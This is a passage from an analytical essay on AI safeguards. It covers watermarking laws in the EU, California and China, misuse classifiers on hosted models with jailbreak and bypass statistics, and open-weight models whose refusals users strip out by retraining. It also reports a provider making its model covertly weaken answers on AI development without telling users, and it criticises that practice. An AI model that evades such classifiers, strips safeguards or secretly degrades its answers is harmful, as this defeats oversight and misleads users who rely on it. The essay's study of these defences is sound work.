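California's law covers less content. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the duties apply to images, video and audio but not to text, so California does not require a text watermark like Claude's. Where feasible, the hidden mark must name the provider and the AI system and give the time of creation and a unique identifier. The State of California's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) also requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically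 feasible.

The penalty in California is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a provider left out its marks for a year and a court counted one violation a day, the provider would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for a large AI company. If the court instead counted each unmarked picture as a violation, the provider would owe the same amount after 365 pictures.

China requires a hidden mark in the file's metadata, which is the kind of hidden mark that is easiest to lose. It encourages watermarks but does not require them.

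### Operators that build on someone else's model

In EU law, a provider is generally whoever offers an AI system under its own name. A business that builds an image app on another company's model is therefore also a provider and must make sure its pictures are marked. In the 2025 audit of 50 image generators, such businesses were much less likely to mark their pictures than the companies that developed the models.

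A model's developer has no duty under Article 50 unless it also offers its own system. Slaughter and May (2026) note that the first draft of the Code would have imposed firm obligations on model developers who signed it. The final version only encourages them to build in watermarks, which fits the wording of the Act but leaves the work to businesses that may know little about watermarking. An app maker can use the developer's marks but is still responsible if they are missing or inadequate. It therefore has a reason to choose a model that already marks its output, and developers may add marks to attract these customers.

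In California, a provider that licenses its system to an operator must require by contract that the operator keep the system able to add the hidden mark. If the provider learns that the operator has disabled this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the operator must stop using the system. This is a legal version of a tamper lockout, because an operator that disables the mark loses the model its product depends on.

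The lockout depends on the provider finding out about a violation, and providers have little incentive to look for one because they could lose a paying customer. The rule also covers only changes that leave the system unable to add a mark. If the system adds a mark and the app then loses it while resizing the picture, the operator may not have broken the rule.

Under *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an operator that keeps using the system after losing its license faces only a court order and the other side's legal costs. The limited penalty hardly matters when the model runs on the provider's computers, where the provider can cut off access, but the provider cannot take back a model that the operator has downloaded.

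### Models that people can download

The Commission's Code exempts developers of open-source systems from having to forbid removal by contract. They only have to mention in the documentation that users should leave the metadata in place. When the software runs on the user's own computer, the Code also relaxes its rules on protecting the secret key that signs the metadata. The key would have to be on that computer too, and anyone who extracted it could sign false records. These rules would not stop a user from deleting the line of code that adds a watermark, as users of Stable Diffusion could.

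From January 1, 2027, California will prohibit websites that offer these models for download from knowingly making available any AI system that doesn't add the required marks. This resembles EPA's focus on the sellers of diesel defeat devices, since a few websites serve a very large number of users. But a site could comply by offering a version that adds the marks, even if every user then switched them off. It is also unclear whether the rule covers models from small developers, who have no duty to add marks.

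### Users and the makers of removal tools

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organizations and professionals to disclose deepfakes they make with AI, as well as some AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, so a hobbyist who posts a deepfake of a politician does not have to label it.

The Code requires signatories' terms of service to forbid anyone to intentionally remove or tamper with metadata, with exceptions for purposes such as security audits and research. The required ban doesn't mention watermarks, so a user who paraphrases Claude's text to remove one would not violate it. Edwards found nothing in Anthropic's consumer terms that directly forbids removal, although a general ban on "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" might cover it. She doubts that Anthropic would sue the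 developer of a removal tool, because doing so would cause anger online.

Such terms probably deter few people in any case, because a provider can't see what a user does to a file after downloading it.

The AI Act places no duty on makers of removal tools. The Code forbids signatories to sell or advertise tools for circumventing marks, but the independent developers who wrote the tools for Claude's watermark have little reason to sign. British law makes it a crime to supply hacking tools, but Edwards concludes that removing a watermark probably isn't hacking. She expects a different deterrent to develop in copyright and consumer protection cases, where lawyers may treat the use of a removal tool as evidence of guilt.

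China goes furthest. Article 10 of its Measures forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required marks, or to supply tools or services for doing so. This resembles the US ban on selling devices that defeat emission controls, but is probably harder to enforce, because anyone with a copy of a free program can pass it on.

Article 9 allows a provider to give users content without a visible label if the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labeling it. The provider must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months, and the hidden mark remains in the file. A designer who wants an unlabeled picture therefore doesn't need a removal tool, and the provider has a record of any fraudster who asks for such a picture. But the provider also records innocent users, which is a serious loss of privacy for someone making political satire, for example.

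### What happens when someone uploads a file

A content credential contains a short code calculated from the file's data. When someone uploads a picture, the social network usually compresses it and writes a new file. If the software copies only the picture, the credential is lost, even if the user wanted to keep it. If the software also copies the old credential unchanged, the code would no longer match the compressed picture, and a checking tool would report that someone had altered it. To preserve the credential, the network has to add a signed entry that records its changes and refers back to the original.

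Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of AI pictures start with a credential, apps preserve 90% of those credentials, users keep 95% of what remains, and social networks preserve 30% of what they receive. Viewers then get a credential with 24% of the pictures. That figure would rise only to 26% if no user removed a credential, but to 81% if the networks preserved every credential they received.

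The available audits suggest that platforms lose or ignore many marks. Indicator's two tests found many AI-generated posts without labels, but they don't show how many credentials survived. A label may be missing because the generator never added a mark, the upload destroyed it, or the platform didn't read it.

The Washington Post ran a smaller test in October 2025 that came closer to isolating the platforms' part. The sample was tiny, a single AI-generated video uploaded to eight platforms, but the reporters knew that it had a content credential when they uploaded it. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in the description, where many would not look.

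The EU has left this step largely up to the platforms. The Code only encourages signatories that run a platform or search engine to preserve metadata. Very large platforms also have a general duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to reduce the risks their services create for society. But Slaughter and May find it unclear who would be liable if someone stripped the marks from a deepfake and it then spread widely. The provider could argue that its mark was as robust as the technology allowed, and the platform could argue that it never received a marked file.

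From January 1, 2027, California will directly regulate how social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users handle provenance data. They must detect data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it indicates that content came from AI or from a camera, and let users inspect the data. They must also not knowingly strip it, as far as this is technically feasible. The ban covers only data that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. Platforms can therefore still delete details such as where someone took a photo, which removes one of their better reasons for stripping everything.

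The word "knowingly" in the California rule may protect a platform whose old software deletes metadata by default, at least until someone tells the platform about it. The rule on inspection also worried copyright owners, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), because one way to comply is to let users download the content together with its data. In April 2026 the committee proposed letting users download the data alone and banning the removal of data from downloaded content. On September 30, the governor signed the State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 2713* (2026), which amends the platform rules.

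China has required platforms to check uploads since September 2025. If a platform finds a hidden mark in the metadata, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user declares the content as AI-generated, it must say that the content may be AI-generated. If there is no mark or declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. This last rule can apply even if the mark has been removed and the user is dishonest, but it relies on detectors that can be wrong, and a false label could discredit a genuine photograph.

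### Whether companies will comply only on paper

A company can meet a vague legal duty by creating something that looks like compliance but does little. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this in 1992 in her work on US civil rights law. Many employers responded to that law by setting up offices and written policies, which showed attention to the law whether or not they changed hiring or promotion. The equivalent here would be a thoroughly documented watermark that rarely survives an upload.

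The Commission's Code sets no minimum detection rate and states that there is no quantitative metric for effectiveness. Until recognized tests exist, companies test their marks with their own internal benchmarks. They may bring in independent experts but don't have to. Common edits made the watermark of Fernandez and colleagues much harder to detect, so a company that tested mainly mild edits could truthfully report a high score.

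The August 2026 study by Indicator and WITNESS found few working public detectors, which somewhat supports this worry. But some of the providers may still have been within the transition period, so the result is better evidence of how ready they were than of whether they broke the law.

Outsiders will find it easier to check companies' claims if the Code works as intended. Signatories must give researchers, journalists and civil society organizations free and unlimited access to their detectors. A university could then generate 1,000 pictures, post them on several platforms, download them again and count the surviving marks. IPTC notes that a fact-checker currently has to upload a picture to each company's tool in turn. The Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the file that shows which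 detector to use.

Even a weak mark has considerable value if most people leave it alone, as Edwards expects. Suppose the law raised the share of image generators with machine-readable marks from the 2025 audit's 38% to 90%. If all the generators were equally popular and users stripped 10% of the marks, 81% of AI pictures would still have a mark when people posted them. Many of those pictures could mislead someone even though their makers meant no harm. For example, others might share an invented photo of a flood as news.

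But widespread marking also makes unmarked pictures look more trustworthy. Suppose that half of the pictures in a feed were AI-generated. If none had marks, any given picture would have a 50% chance of being AI-generated. If 81% of the AI-generated pictures had marks, then 59.5 of every 100 pictures in the feed would be unmarked, and only 9.5 of those, or 16%, would be AI-generated. Viewers would then have good reason to trust unmarked pictures, so a fraudster gains more by removing a mark as marking becomes more common.

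The committee's analysis also describes how someone could dismiss a genuine photo as fake by first running it through an AI system that leaves it almost unchanged but adds a watermark. Edwards worries that platforms will start to treat a mark, or the lack of one, as a sign that content is deceptive or unlawful. She cites a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 that found no major platform filtering content by watermark, as opposed to labeling it. If platforms began to filter this way, honest users would lose some of their audience by leaving the marks on, and far more of these users would have a reason to remove the marks.

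I think the marks are still worth requiring on these numbers, because ordinary AI pictures far outnumber deliberate frauds.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Regulators in the EU and California have had little time to enforce these rules. The EU's transition period for older systems ended only on December 2, 2026, and the duties California imposes on platforms and download sites have not yet begun. The clearest effects so far are changes companies made themselves, such as the text watermarks from Anthropic and OpenAI.

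The European Commission says enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. National authorities will judge other companies' methods case by case, which could produce different standards in different countries. The Commission's AI Office will handle some cases, and it must publish its decisions on violations along with the company's name and any penalty. In California, only the attorney general and city and county lawyers can sue for the penalties. Someone who loses money to an unmarked deepfake can't use the Act to sue the company that failed to mark it.

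## Misuse classifiers on models that the provider hosts

Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are hosted models, meaning the provider runs the model and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. A misuse classifier for a hosted model can stay on the provider's computers. Users then have no copy of its code to delete, whereas anyone who has a watermarked picture or text can try to remove the watermark.

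Users can still word a harmful request so that the classifier misses it, switch to another company's model, complain until the provider loosens the classifier, or apply for an exemption. Anthropic's models provide evidence on all four options, because the company has published detailed test results and changed its classifiers several times under pressure. However, the company also benefits if those results look good.

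### From request to flag

Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models, usually smaller than the one they guard. The training method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of rules called a constitution. The rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then uses the rules to write harmful and harmless training examples. If a new danger appears, the provider can edit the rules and retrain the classifier.

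The 2025 system worked in four steps:

1. An input classifier reads the user's whole request and scores how likely it is to be harmful.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the request. Otherwise the model begins to answer.
3. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates again how likely the complete answer is to be harmful.
4. If that estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer, even in the middle of a sentence.

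A classifier with a lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. On dangerous subjects, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin.

A provider can respond to a flagged request without refusing it. When the classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, Anthropic's own apps pass it to a weaker Claude model, which answers instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that businesses using the API got a refusal by default but could turn on the same fallback. Unlike an app maker, who can leave out a marking tool, these businesses couldn't leave out the classifier.

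The fallback greatly reduces what an honest user loses. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 graduate-level science questions. It scored 93% when the weaker model answered the flagged ones, and 56% when every refusal counted as a wrong answer. With a fallback, a user who evades the classifier gains only the difference between the two models' answers. That difference is small for a student with a biology question, but it could be large for someone designing a virus.

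### Attack success, refusals and computing cost

Sharma and colleagues first had people try to break a prototype. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on almost any question in a field. The participants had to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. A software error made one report look successful by letting up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

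The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They increased the computation required by 23.7%.

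The automated attempts included techniques that the classifiers had not seen in training, but no person was adapting to this version's weaknesses. A determined attacker would probably succeed more than 5% of the time.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed how to provide this protection with much less computation. Its final system begins with a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity as it writes. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the numbers that the probe uses. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, and the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

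Paid testers tried to get this system and three earlier ones to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. In the table, a bypass counts as serious if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
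| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older system added about as much to the cost of running the model as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%. A provider has little reason to drop a protection that cheap, though it might be tempted to if the protection added a quarter to its computing bill.

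The evidence for better security is weaker. At the older system's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Disguising a request to evade a classifier can also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of disguised request on Claude Opus 4, using difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with the other. Someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one gains much less from such a bypass. The researchers still worry about the gap between the two results, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce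 accuracy less.

When someone finds a bypass, the provider can close it for every user at once by retraining the classifier. Every attempt also passes through the provider's computers, so attackers can't experiment unobserved the way wearers of Meta's glasses can. Anthropic, for example, looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

### What false alarms cost honest users

Most of a classifier's flags are false when harmful requests are rare, as with the detector for rare watermarks. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million requests, it makes about 10 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so about 99% of the requests it flags are harmless. Halving the false-alarm rate would still leave about 500 false flags.

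One false alarm in every 1,000 requests is a trivial nuisance for the average user, but false alarms aren't spread evenly. If 1% of the million requests concern biology or chemistry, and all the false alarms fall on those 10,000, the classifier wrongly blocks one in ten of them. A working chemist would run into it daily, even though a novelist might never learn that it exists. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false alarms more noticeably on chemistry questions.

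Fable 5 shows the same pattern. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Outside testers, who ask unusually technical questions, encountered fallbacks and refusals more often. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in one broad set of tests and refusals on about 35% of the tasks in another. Vals AI got refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

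So a small group of specialists bears most of the burden of these classifiers. They are also the users best able to evaluate a rival model, and they often choose software for a whole company.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 openly redirected users who asked about cybersecurity or biology. On one other subject, the development of advanced AI models, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user.

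Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Researchers noticed within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access in this underhand way. A day after the release, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible.

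The company explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Hiding a restriction does help, since people are unlikely to evade one they don't know about or switch to another model because of it. But this depends on misleading the user. An engineer who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the problem was hard or the safeguard had weakened the answer, and might have built on it for weeks.

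Critics also questioned who benefited from the restriction. Anthropic's stated concern was that AI development might move too fast, and a restriction that slowed it would then benefit the public. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its own best model for the work it was hindering elsewhere. Users have less reason to accept a restriction for the public's sake if it also holds back the provider's competitors.

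Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. It now sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user, and it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

### Pressure to tighten, then to loosen

Two days after the apology, on June 12, the US government pushed in the opposite direction by imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

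Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the situation a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

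Whether or not the order was justified, it made a weak classifier expensive for the provider, because Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its best public model. Nobody imposed a comparable loss on Google when it let users turn off the visible logo on AI pictures. Providers may therefore resist complaints about classifiers for longer than complaints about marks, at least where a government is monitoring them.

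Anthropic began to loosen Fable 5's safeguards once the model was available again. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, says the company had knowingly launched the model with almost all biology blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic had since consulted experts, rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

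Fewer fallbacks can mean the classifier has become more accurate, the provider has accepted more risk, or both. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses. Its post gives no figure for how many such requests either version misses, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the public lost, if any.

Changes to the cybersecurity safeguards followed at the start of September with a new version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the release partly as an answer to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a new policy that let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. The post also describes the change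 as 60% fewer false alarms. The two descriptions agree if almost all the interventions had been false alarms, as in the example of a million requests.

Anthropic made a less noticed concession on data retention. To use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to evaluate the model because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic has since designed a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, but it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until that system was ready. A classifier that examines one conversation can miss an attack spread over many, so the lack of retention may have weakened the protection more than some of the changes to the classifiers did.

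Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). He gave no numbers, and his customers already switch models easily, so his account doesn't show whether users in general left. The complaints still led to changes, and by September most of what specialists had objected to in June was weaker or gone.

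### Exemptions for vetted users

A provider can also keep the classifier strict for the public and relax it for people who show that they need to do the blocked work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, for everyone and to allow benign ones, such as debugging. The other two groups cover work that both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic treats breaking into a system to test its security as high-risk and scanning public services as low-risk. A classifier can't determine from a request to break into a system whether the owner hired the person to test it.

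The Cyber Verification Program is meant to supply that missing fact. Applicants identify themselves, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections against account theft. Anthropic promises a decision or a request for more information within seven business days, according to its help page *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026. The program has three tiers of access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest. Members generally have to accept data retention, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access.

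One user found the process easy. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a blocked request. The error message linked to the application form and suggested switching to an older Claude model, and approval came a few days later.

Biologists had to wait longer. Fable 5 blocked nearly all their work from June. In August, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a separate life sciences program, and in September it still expected to open enrollment to scientists "soon". Until then, most had to use a weaker Claude model or another provider. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now offers its most capable model for this research to vetted organizations through its verification programs.

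### When an operator wants the filter off

If an operator that builds on Claude could switch off the classifier for its whole app, one approval would cover everyone who used the app. If one of a security scanner's 10,000 customers were a criminal, that person would also get the unfiltered model.

Anthropic designed its rules to prevent this. An organization using Google's or Microsoft's cloud links its account to Anthropic's portal, and approval covers work on the organization's own code and systems. Doing security work for customers requires separate approval, and the organization's own staff must operate the model and hand over only the finished result, such as a report or repaired code. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves. Some coding tools made by other companies let users apply individually, so the exemption covers the verified person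 or organization rather than everyone who uses the tool.

Denying operators an opt-out protects the public better than allowing one, but operators lose business. A company that wants to sell a penetration-testing product built on Claude can't get the exemption it needs, even if it is honest, so it has a strong reason to build on a rival's model.

### Whether exemptions reduce evasion and switching

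A user approved for an exemption can get the blocked answers openly and has no reason to evade the classifier. A criminal has to reveal their identity or forge one to get an exemption, and may prefer to keep looking for a bypass. Exemptions should therefore reduce evasion mainly among honest users.

Suppose 900 frustrated professionals and 100 criminals are trying to get around a classifier. If exemptions satisfy 80% of the professionals, 180 professionals and 100 criminals remain. The criminals' share rises from 10% to 36%, and investigators have 280 suspicious accounts to examine instead of 1,000. Exemptions also reduce complaints from the users whose complaints are most influential, which makes it easier for the provider to stay strict with everyone else.

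These predictions are inferred from incentives. Nobody appears to have published data on whether approved users evade the classifiers less or remain customers longer. Anthropic could check by comparing applicants' flagged requests and spending before and after approval.

The effect on switching to other models is probably smaller. An application can take a week, while trying another model takes minutes. Some people can't get approval. Anthropic is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and with those in countries where the authorities could force them to share access. Others won't accept the data retention, and a student who asks two questions about toxins a year won't fill in an application.

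Exemptions also make approved accounts worth stealing, because an attacker who takes one over doesn't need a jailbreak. An employee of an approved firm could misuse its access too. Anthropic has given members of the lowest tier until December 15, 2026, to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. These rules make theft harder, but they also burden small security firms that have no one to manage their accounts.

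Anthropic can also limit switching by blocking only what users can't get elsewhere. After Fable 5 returned, the company said it aimed to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Blocking a task that a rival's model can already do sends honest customers away and barely slows an attacker.

This standard falls whenever a competitor releases a stronger model with weaker filters. Anthropic then has to choose between a block that protects hardly anyone and no block. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, comes from a Chinese company that lets people download its models and run them on their own machines, where no provider can keep a classifier in place.

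## Safeguards in models that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it offline, and the developer never learns what the user asks.

A developer can supply a filter with a downloadable model, much like the classifiers on hosted models. But the filter is a separate program, so users can choose not to run it, as with Stable Diffusion's watermark. More often, developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Users can't skip this refusal because it is part of the weights, but they have the weights and can change them.

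Refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares models before and after their safeguards are removed. Removal raised the models' compliance with dangerous biology requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%, but hardly changed their scores on a test of related biology. In Meta's Llama 3 family, those scores ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, so a user who alters a larger model gets access to more knowledge.

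Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, without much success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, consistently undo the earlier methods. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have, whereas Meta could update glasses it had already sold. A tamper lockout doesn't help either, because a downloaded model has everything it needs to run, leaving the developer no function to withhold.

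### Counting altered models

Researchers have searched Hugging Face for altered models in several ways. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched by keyword. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced which models derive from which. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) combined keywords with a list of prolific accounts.

| Study | Search method | Result |
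|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Words such as "uncensored" in names, tags and descriptions, up to September 2025 | 8,608 altered models |
| Lin and colleagues | Started with 1,218 known models and followed family ties and shared training data | 11,598 models without safeguards |
| Garcia and colleagues | Keywords in several languages and everything from 15 accounts, January 2024 to March 2026, sorted by an AI model | 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies |

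These totals measure different things. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", so the count may include models that people adapted for interactive fiction without altering the safeguards. Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 models and found that all of them lacked safeguards. But some models in their total never had any to remove, including the most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads. Garcia and colleagues used an AI model to sort their results and no human checked its work, so the error rate is unknown.

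The growth in altered models is easier to trust than the totals, because each team used the same method throughout. Garcia and colleagues found about 89 newly altered models a month before November 2025, when software that automates the process came out, and about 338 a month afterward. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

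Most people who want a model without its safeguards only have to download one that someone else has altered. Emissions controls have to be removed from each diesel truck separately, but one person can alter a model for thousands of others. Compressed copies make this easier still, because they run on ordinary home computers.

Sokhansanj also tested whether altered models comply with harmful requests, giving 50 requests on subjects such as fraud and disinformation to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. Counting partial answers as compliance, the unaltered models complied with 19.2% of requests on average and the altered ones with 80.0%. Size made no consistent difference, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

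The comparison is rough because the five unaltered models were not the originals of all 20 altered ones. One of the five complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. But the gap between the two groups is so large that a better-matched comparison would probably give a similar result. A model may also comply but give an answer that wouldn't work. A small model, for example, may explain how to make a poison but get the chemistry wrong.

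### What share of models or users this is

None of these counts gives a removal rate, because nobody knows how many models had safeguards to begin with. Sokhansanj's 8,608 models were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million on Hugging Face at the time. But the 2 million include speech, image and other models that were never trained to refuse anything. If only 200,000 of them descended from a model with trained refusals, the share would be about 4%.

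Downloads should be a better guide to use, and they too suggest that only a minority of people use the altered models. Those models had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, while a single popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. But the number of downloads can be very different from the number of users. A company that started 100 new cloud computers a day and downloaded the model on each would add 36,500 downloads a year, while a website could download it once and serve a million visitors. Hugging Face had no figures for about a tenth of the altered models, and it doesn't count copies that people share elsewhere.

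Even a perfect count of users wouldn't show what they did with the models. NPR points out that the developers can't monitor this, since the models run on users' own machines.

### Why people want a model that doesn't refuse

Some people want altered models for plainly harmful purposes. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls. Others have lawful reasons. Unaltered models sometimes refuse harmless requests, security researchers need to study attacks, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot.

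The best evidence on the mix of uses comes from software that people build on these models. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 such applications on GitHub and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve either lawful or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of the total. However, the sample includes only published code, and careful criminals have good reason to keep theirs private.

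The provider of a hosted model can relax one restriction for an honest user who applies for an exemption and keep the rest, but nobody can do this for a model on the user's own computer. A security researcher whose model refuses to analyze malware may therefore download a version that also gives instructions for explosives, which the researcher doesn't want. Unnecessary refusals create demand for altered models, so making refusals more precise would probably reduce that demand among honest users.

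Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals from AI models, objects to refusals altogether. He told NPR that the models are tools, much like search engines, and that a very small group of companies decides what they may answer. He also argued that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever".

His concern about who decides is reasonable, especially when a model refuses requests over politics or taste. It is less persuasive for weapons, because the people at risk never agreed to the user's choice. The comparison with a search engine also overlooks that a chatbot can encourage the user. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism center, told NPR that some altered chatbots respond enthusiastically to bomb plans, and he worried about the effect on an isolated person.

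### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer could instead make sure the model never learns the dangerous material. Removing the model's refusals would then gain the user little, because the model would lack the information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach with biology relevant to weapons.

Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every training document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
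2. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and judged whether they really contained the unwanted material or only looked similar, as a medical article might.

The classifier stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, because the word search, which needs little computation, had already dealt with most of the documents.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, they used the classifier in the last phase of training, which roughly halved the share of documents discarded in that phase.

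The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge, to avoid teaching anyone to make a weapon. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on relevant biology texts. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could.

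That amount of text would fill a few thousand books, which is probably more than an amateur would collect and prepare, but it is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training. A government or a well-funded group could collect far more. The experiment therefore shows that filtering makes the safeguard much harder to remove, but it doesn't show that removal is impossible.

Filtering also fails if the user already has the information. When the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material reduced this problem, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. Filtering therefore protects less against experts, who already have the papers, than against people who don't know what to look for.

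For most users, a filtered model is as good as an unfiltered one. A novelist or an accountant has no reason to restore the missing virology or switch to a model that has it. A vaccine researcher does lose useful information, and the developer can't easily restore it for that person alone. The developer could keep a second, unfiltered model for vetted scientists, but would have to host it rather than release it for download.

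It isn't clear how well the method works on much larger models. The experiment used small models, and the researchers didn't train them to compete with the best models of their size. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

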